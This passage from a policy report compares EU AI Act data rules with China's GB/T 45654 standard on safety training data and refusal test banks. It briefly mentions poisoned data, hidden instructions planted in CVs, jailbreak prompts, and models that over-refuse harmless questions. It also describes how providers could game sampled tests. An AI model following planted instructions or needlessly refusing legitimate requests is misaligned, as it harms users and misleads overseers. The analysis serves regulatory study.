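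### The unfinished data standard

Providers of high-risk systems were supposed to have a technical standard explaining what "sufficiently representative" requires in practice. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of such standards in 2023. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities then have to prove that the provider broke the law.

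The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

The draft standard on data is prEN 18284. Its scope includes "metrics and methodology" for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Experts worked on the draft for three days in Delft in January 2026 and planned to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body,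 still listed it as under development in July. By late October, only one of the requested standards had been published, the one on quality management.

The earlier standard's public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, and the European Parliament gives October 2026 as its publication date. If the enquiry on the data standard closed in December 2026 and the remaining steps took as long, that standard would appear around September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Firms would have to design their datasets before it was published.

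Davenport, who convenes the working group, presented an outline of the June 2025 draft that includes two subjects relevant to safety data. One is poisoned data, meaning examples an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. Safety datasets are full of text written by attackers or in imitation of them, so a crude filter for poisoned data might delete much of what the developer deliberately collected. The other is the "semantic independence of testing data". Li and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same generator, as safety researchers sometimes do, and their model refused far fewer harmless prompts on their own test than on outside benchmarks. A strict rule on independence would expose such gaps.

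According to ETUC, a companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, deals with "bias that is not intended by the AI provider or AI deployer". It would seem not to cover the firm's deliberate inclusion of many white-text CVs, but it would cover the distrust of one community's names.

Other frameworks don't fill the gap. The published ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in general. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), for example, describes common processes for organisations of any type or size, not how to interpret the wording of Article 10. Medical-device regulators in the United States have an easier problem because a device for reading mammograms, for example, has an intended patient population, and their 2021 principles call for datasets that are representative of that population.

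Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. It refers providers to a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to demonstrate compliance but which doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

### Why the requirement fits foundation models badly

If the EU extended Article 10 to foundation models, the first problem would be its requirement that data be representative "in view of the intended purpose". The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality". The same model may serve a pharmacy and a school, and data that is representative of the pharmacy would misrepresent the school, and vice versa.

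Model providers do have to describe a purpose of some kind, because Annex XII requires them to list the tasks a model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into and its acceptable use policies. But a list of tasks such as "drafting text, writing code and answering questions" does not specify what share of the questions should be about medicines or spyware.

Even a fairly specific purpose does not determine the target distribution. The invented chatbot discussed earlier had one purpose, to answer the public's questions safely, but pathogen requests made up between 0% and about 33% of its data across the five target distributions compared. The developer could defend each target as serving that purpose, and the text would give an inspector no basis for calling one sufficiently representative and another not.

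This vagueness is a bigger problem for a legal duty than for an engineering goal, because a developer who misjudges the target can test the model and change the training mix, while a provider needs to know beforehand what a regulator will accept. Without knowing that, the provider will choose whatever data is easiest to justify. For many providers, that would be data that matches recent traffic, which leaves out the rare requests that safety data is meant to cover.

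### Why it can accommodate skewed data

The opposing argument also starts from a system's purpose, which can include withstanding attacks. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. A firm that trained only on typical CVs could satisfy Article 10, read literally as a demand for a miniature of the population, but fail to meet Article 15. Reading Article 10 as a demand for coverage avoids this conflict, which is a good reason to prefer that reading.

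However, Article 15 justifies only some kinds of safety data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes natural robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data, from robustness against deliberate attacks. The Article covers both, but its rule on attacks applies only to unauthorised third parties. That includes an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, but probably not a recruiter with a login who uses the tool to find a colleague's home address. The firm would therefore have to justify training against the recruiter's kind of misuse on the basis of the tool's purpose.

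Article 15 also requires the firm to declare the tool's accuracy in its instructions for use, and a figure based on a skewed sample can mislead buyers. If half the CVs in the firm's test set contain hidden instructions, it should reweight the results to match real frequencies before it reports accuracy. The case for coverage is strong for training and for finding failures, but weaker for reporting how often they happen.

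The second argument for a good fit rests on Article 10(2), which requires a provider's data governance to deal with "the relevant design choices" and with assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This is close to Kruskal and Mosteller's advice that statisticians use the word "representative" only when they explain how they obtained the sample. A provider can declare that it skewed its data and give its reasons.

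A useful entry in the hiring firm's files might record that about 0.2% of real CVs contain hidden instructions, that 10% of the training CVs do, and that the firm chose 10% to cover eight known tricks in Polish and English. An inspector could calculate from these figures that the skew multiplies the odds of an attack by

$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.002/0.998} \approx 55.$$

If the tool has learned the training frequencies, it would give an unusual but honest-looking CV about a 53% chance of containing an attack when the real chance is 2%. The inspector would then know to ask how many honest applicants in a random sample the tool rejects. Without the two percentages, nobody outside the firm would know to ask this.

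A well-documented dataset can still fail to be sufficiently representative, because paragraphs 2 and 3 are separate requirements. A provider also writes its own statement of purpose, and could word it to suit the data it already has. That would be harder if the provider recorded the purpose and assumptions before collecting the data, much as OpenAI registered its forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

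Article 10 suits a system like the hiring tool reasonably well, provided that regulators read "representative" as coverage for a stated purpose and judge the data together with test results. It would suit a foundation model poorly, and the EU was right not to apply it there. The weak point is the information the model's developer must give the hiring firm. The firm needs to know how many safety examples the developer used, which languages they covered, and how often the model refuses harmless requests, but Annex XII doesn't clearly require the developer to disclose any of this. The Commission could add these items without a new law, since Article 53 lets it amend the annex as the technology develops.

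## China's separate rules for safety data

Unlike Article 10 of the AI Act, Chinese rules treat safety data as a distinct kind of training data, with its own quality criteria and minimum amounts. The main text is the national standard GB/T 45654, in effect since 1 November 2025 and translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard calls for "representative" test questions, as Article 10 does for data, but it sets numerical criteria for representativeness.

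### A recommended standard used for approval

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard. A compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions covers four Chinese standards on generative AI from 2025 and lists only one, on labels for AI-generated content, as mandatory. Most of the test numbers in GB/T 45654 have an even weaker status because they are in an appendix marked as informative in the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025).

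In practice, companies have good reason to follow the standard. According to its introduction, it supports the filing of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. China Media Project reports that a model is legal for use in China only after a successful filing with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (available from ETO AGORA), the 2024 document that preceded the standard, required providers to assess their service using the document's methods when filing and to submit the assessment report. A company that ignores a recommended test may therefore have trouble getting its product approved.

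### Functional and safety annotation

GB/T 45654 divides labeled training data into functional annotation, which teaches a model to complete tasks, and safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. Some of the details come from a companion standard on labeling, GB/T 45674, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025).

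| | Functional annotation | Safety annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Built around the main safety risks; the labeling rules should cover all 31 |
| Human review | Spot check of every batch | A reviewer approves every item |
| Storage | No separate rule | Should be kept apart |
| Risky content | Barred from prompts and answers | Barred only from the answers the model should learn |

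The labeling rules "should" cover all 31 risks and the data "should" be stored separately, which makes both optional in the assessment. Reviewing every data item is compulsory.

GB/T 45674 gives sample items for both functional and safety data. A request to introduce the city of Beijing is functional. A request for help downloading pirated software is safety data, and the sample answer is a refusal that cites copyright law and suggests free legal alternatives. A question about how to build a perpetual motion machine is also safety data, and the sample answer explains why physics rules it out. Safety data under the standard therefore includes some questions that are merely easy to answer wrongly.

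The labeling standard also recommends at least 200 safety items for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total, and that safety items make up at least 3% of all labeled data. The 3% minimum is the stricter of the two for datasets with more than about 207,000 items. In a 2024 draft, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the figure was 30% of fine-tuning data.

None of the general training mixes compared at the start of this report would have met the draft figure, since the highest share of safety data was 15%. The Allen Institute's mixes all meet the final figure. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* would need roughly 800,000 safety examples to meet it, instead of about 4,000. But an assessor only has to look at the share, which isn't among the results needed to pass.

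These minimums count items by risk, so a provider could reach 200 with many versions of a few questions. Reviewers have to check for repetitive wording, but that wouldn't catch the same idea in different words. The standard also sets no minimum for harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, although in the experiments on over-refusal, such examples did much to keep a model from refusing too often.

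### What "representative" means in the test banks

Providers must also build banks of test questions. Under the standard, a bank is "comprehensive" if it is large enough and covers every language and medium the service supports. It is "representative" if it has at least a set number of questions in each listed category, so the term refers to coverage of the categories and not to the proportions of real use.

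| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum per category | Questions fixed by these minimums | Sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,130 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 17 risks | 340 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics | 260 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

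The provider can fill the remaining places as it likes, and has to update the banks at least once a month.

The "must refuse" bank covers the 17 risks that the standard lists under socialist core values and discrimination. Privacy violations are in a different group, so the bank doesn't have to include requests to put spyware on a partner's phone. The full list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly mention help with hacking or biological weapons, though broad entries such as endangering national security or a person's health could cover them.

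The more unusual "must not refuse" bank covers topics that include China's political system, culture, geography and history, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model made safe by refusing anything suspicious would fail. Article 10 has no comparable limit on over-refusal.

A provider of a specialised model may leave out topics that its service doesn't deal with, but must then cover them in the "must refuse" bank. A medical chatbot could therefore have to refuse questions about history. For a general service, the fixed list avoids the difficult question of what data represents a foundation model's "intended purpose", but it applies the same categories to a pharmacy and a school.

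### What a sample of 300 can show

On a sample of 300 questions that a model should answer, a limit of 5% allows 15 refusals. If the model's true refusal rate across a very large bank is $p$, its chance of passing is

$$P(X \le 15) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{300}{k} p^k (1-p)^{300-k}.$$

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 98% |
| 4% | 85% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 6% | 28% |
| 7% | 10% |
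| 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The test reliably catches a model that refuses a tenth of these questions, but a model with a true rate of 7% passes about one time in ten. A model exactly at the limit fails more than four times in ten. The same figures apply to the "must refuse" bank if $p$ is the share of questions that the model answers instead of refusing.

The assessment method doesn't limit how many samples a provider may draw. A model with a true rate of 7% has about a 42% chance of passing at least once in five independent samples.

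If the bank has only 500 questions and the model refuses 35 of them, a sample of 300 contains most of the bank, and the model passes only about one time in forty. But how often the model would refuse questions outside the bank remains uncertain, because the 500 are a small selection from everything people might ask on these topics.

The test is weakest at detecting problems confined to one category. Suppose a model refuses all 20 questions about one topic, such as ethnicity, and answers the other 480 in the bank. A sample of 300 would contain 12 of those refusals on average, and the model would pass about 95% of the time. It could likewise answer every question in the "must refuse" bank that promotes ethnic hatred and usually pass. The standard requires at least 20 questions per category but sets no pass mark for individual categories, which loses much of the benefit of covering them all.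 Testing the whole bank and reporting each category separately would take little extra work.

### Pass marks and real traffic

Like other benchmark rates, a refusal rate on these banks has to be multiplied by the share of real requests that fall on the bank's topics. If those topics make up 1% of a coding assistant's requests, a 4% rate would mean needless refusals in 0.04% of its traffic. If they make up 30% of a history tutor's requests, the same rate would mean needless refusals in 1.2%.

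The bank also doesn't have to include everyday questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Companies that train heavily on political refusals may need to test their models on such questions, because training one model only on political refusals made it refuse most of the safe prompts in *XSTest*.

Providers write their own question banks, so they can choose easy questions, but the regulator doesn't rely on these alone. A press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* describes officials testing companies' models on batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive. Combining a public minimum with an unseen test makes it harder for providers to prepare only for known questions.

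### Political content in the list of risks

In CSET's translation of the 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the translators distinguish risks that are widely recognised abroad, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, from those specific to "the tightly censored Chinese internet". The current list includes both widely recognised risks, such as promoting terrorism, and risks specific to China, such as subverting state power and harming the national image.

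A 95% refusal rate combines requests that developers in most countries would want refused with criticism that many would want answered. Someone comparing models across countries would need the refusal rate for each risk, which the overall pass mark doesn't show.

The "must not refuse" bank gives political discussion only limited protection. If a provider includes a question about the causes of a famine under Communist rule, refusing to answer it counts against the model. But under the content test, an answer that blames the government could count as harming the national image. The safest answer for the company is therefore one that follows the official account. A refusal count alone would record that answer as a success even if it were false.

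*China’s AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on research in which Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse politically charged questions or answer them inaccurately. We can't conclude from this comparison that GB/T 45654 is the cause, because earlier rules made similar demands and the models also differ in their training data.

### Filtering harmful prompts out of safety data

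GB/T 45654 requires providers to filter all training data and remove "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means content that poses any of 29 risks the standard lists. Its definition of training data includes fine-tuning data. Read literally, the filtering rule would force providers to delete many of the harmful prompts that make safety data useful, even though the standard also suggests fine-tuning on safety data.

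Some prompts create no conflict because they request illegal help without containing illegal content, such as a question about where to download pirated software. A jailbreak that quotes a racist speech and asks for a longer version does contain such content.

The labeling standard sensibly bars risky content only from the answers a model should learn, and it allows harmful answers as the worse example in preference tuning. The other companion standard is stricter. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652, requires that filtered fine-tuning data contain no known risky content. It counts prompts and labeled data as fine-tuning data and makes no exception for safety data.

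Suppose a provider follows the recommendation of 3% safety data, and an assessor considers the prompt in every safety item risky. A sample of 1,000 fine-tuning items would contain about 30 risky prompts, but under GB/T 45652 it should contain none. A separate check in the same standard allows some risky content. It requires 96% of items to be clean when people do the checking and 98% when software does. If the assessor applied this check to the fine-tuning data alone, about 97% of the items would be clean, so the provider would pass the human check and fail the automated one.

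The rules on sources raise a similar problem. Providers may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or unhealthy information, and open datasets count as sources. About 35% of the prompts in HaloGuard's training data are harmful, so a strict assessor could rule out the whole dataset, including the harmless counterparts.

The most workable reading is that the labeling standard governs safety data, because it is more specific, and the filtering rules govern the rest. Storing safety data separately would help, because a provider could then filter everything else strictly without deleting its collection of attacks. But none of the three standards sets out this division, so a cautious provider might remove the most realistic attacks and keep only politely worded ones.

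### Evidence of compliance

CSET's translators say it is "unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures" are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. Their doubt is more convincing for the data rules than for the tests, because an official can put 300 questions to a chatbot in a day but needs internal records to find out whether a reviewer approved every safety item.

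Companies seem to take the tests seriously. In *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, Woo reports for the *Wall Street Journal* that specialised agencies now help companies pass. However, an agency that knows the test well may improve a model's score more than its behaviour.

The regulator may also demand more than the written minimums. According to a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The later standard sets minimums of 2,000 and 500. Either the regulator has relaxed its demands, or companies still prepare far more than the standard requires.

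Providers must tell users about the limitations of their services, but the standard doesn't require them to publish their results on the test banks. Outsiders can test a released chatbot with their own questions, but they have no comparable way to check how many safety examples it was trained on or which risks those examples covered.
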